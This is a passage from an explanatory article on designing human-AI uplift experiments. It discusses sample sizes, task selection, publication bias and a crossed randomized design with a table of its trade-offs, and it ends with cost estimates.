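Smaller differences are much harder to detect. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the best combination of people and AI was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone. By the same formula, a study would need about 210,000 independent answers per condition to detect a difference that small. Using the same questions in both conditions reduces that number, but a 0.4-point lead is still poor evidence that people helped. The participants were members of the public who scored about 19 points below the AI on average, so experts might have added more.

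Comparing individual users requires many answers from each person. If two equally skilled users each have a 75% chance of getting any question right, their scores on a ten-question test will differ by about 15 percentage points on average. If a company ranked its staff by such a test, the order would mostly be due to chance.

### A few tasks standing for all tasks

Adding participants doesn't make up for having too few tasks. In the inventory experiment, the joint advantage had a p-value of 0.0001, but the experiment used only three problems. The researchers calculated the p-value by resampling participants, so it accounts for chance differences in who took part but not for the choice of problems, and a fourth problem might have favoured the model alone.

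Treating the tasks as fixed makes a result look more certain than it is, as Riedl and Weidmann found with the law school questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* estimates uncertainty more accurately by resampling both questions and people when it compares human and joint scores.

The choice of task can also reverse the result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested GitHub's Copilot by asking programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. According to Becker and colleagues, Copilot made those programmers 56% faster, but the group's own trial found a slowdown on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. Neither result measures the effect of AI on programming in general, and both could be right, because a short, self-contained program requires much less knowledge of existing code.

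### Studies that nobody publishes

If researchers publish successes more often than failures, the average published benefit will be too high. In *AutoAnalysis*, as in their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that smaller experiments reported more uplift (p < 0.001), but they found no clear link between experiment size and synergy (p = 0.098). Another method, which estimates how many studies are missing, gave an estimate of zero for both measures.

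The published uplift may therefore be somewhat too high, but missing studies aren't the only possible reason. Small experiments might train people more carefully or use tasks that suit the AI better. Publication bias casts less doubt on the finding that people and AI together usually fail to beat the better of the two alone, since a preference for publishing successes would have made the combination look better.

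### A crossed design

In a better study, experts and novices would both use each model on the same set of tasks. The researchers would draw the tasks at random from a large pool and randomly assign each person a model. Everyone would do some tasks alone and others with the model, in random order. The researchers would also run each model on its own, with a plain prompt and with a prompt they had optimised on separate tasks.

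| Part of the design | What it rules out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to models | Better users choosing the better model | Some people get a model they dislike and may drop out |
| The same tasks for everyone | One group having easier tasks | The study can't measure skill at choosing what to hand over |
| AI alone with a plain prompt | Crediting people with what the model does anyway | A few more runs of the model |
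| AI alone with an optimised prompt | Synergy that comes only from a poor AI-alone prompt | Expert time and extra tasks for practice |
| Equal budgets | Extra time or computation explaining the lead | Researchers have to decide how to compare human hours with computing |
| Replay | Mistaking a better model for better prompts | Cheap for first messages, but unreliable for whole conversations |
| Blind scoring | Graders favouring one condition | Graders' time, and work to remove signs of who wrote what |

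Replay works best for a person's first message. The person wrote later messages in response to the original model's replies, so those messages may make no sense after a different reply.

The conclusion can depend on whether the budget limits time or money. If the person and the model each get ten minutes per task, the model can do far more work. If each gets $20 per task, that may pay for hundreds of attempts by the model but only a few minutes of an expert's time. Researchers could report results under both limits, since an emergency doctor may be short of time and a small company may be short of money.

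Participants know whether they have AI, even when graders work blind. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers with and without an AI agent. They worked significantly faster with it, but all five were coauthors of the study, so they might have tried harder in the condition they expected to do better in. Others can check the detailed session logs the researchers published for signs of this, but they can't rule it out. Length can also sway blind graders, as the doctors' treatment trial showed.

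The people working alone must not use AI, or the study will underestimate uplift. Becker and colleagues found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings. The developer also has to keep the same model version available throughout the study, since an update halfway through would mix the effect of a new model with the effect of practice.

Even this design randomises only the model, not the person's skill. If experts beat novices with the same model on the same tasks, the experts may just know more about the subject. Comparing the two groups' scores without AI helps, but a stronger test would randomly assign people to different ways of directing the model, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues did by giving some participants a prompting overview.

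The main obstacle is cost. Detecting a 5-point effect in one model takes about 2,200 independent answers across two conditions. Finding out whether the effect is 5 points larger with one model than with another takes about 8,700 answers, because the study has to estimate the difference between two effects. With two-hour tasks and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, paying participants would cost about $660,000 for the first study and $2.6 million for the second.

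Practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) have begun to develop standard sets of tasks and testing systems that record which model version each study used. Sharing these could reduce the cost of preparing each trial, but not the hours people have to work. Short tasks would reduce those hours, but they provide weaker evidence about projects in which a person directs an agent for days.
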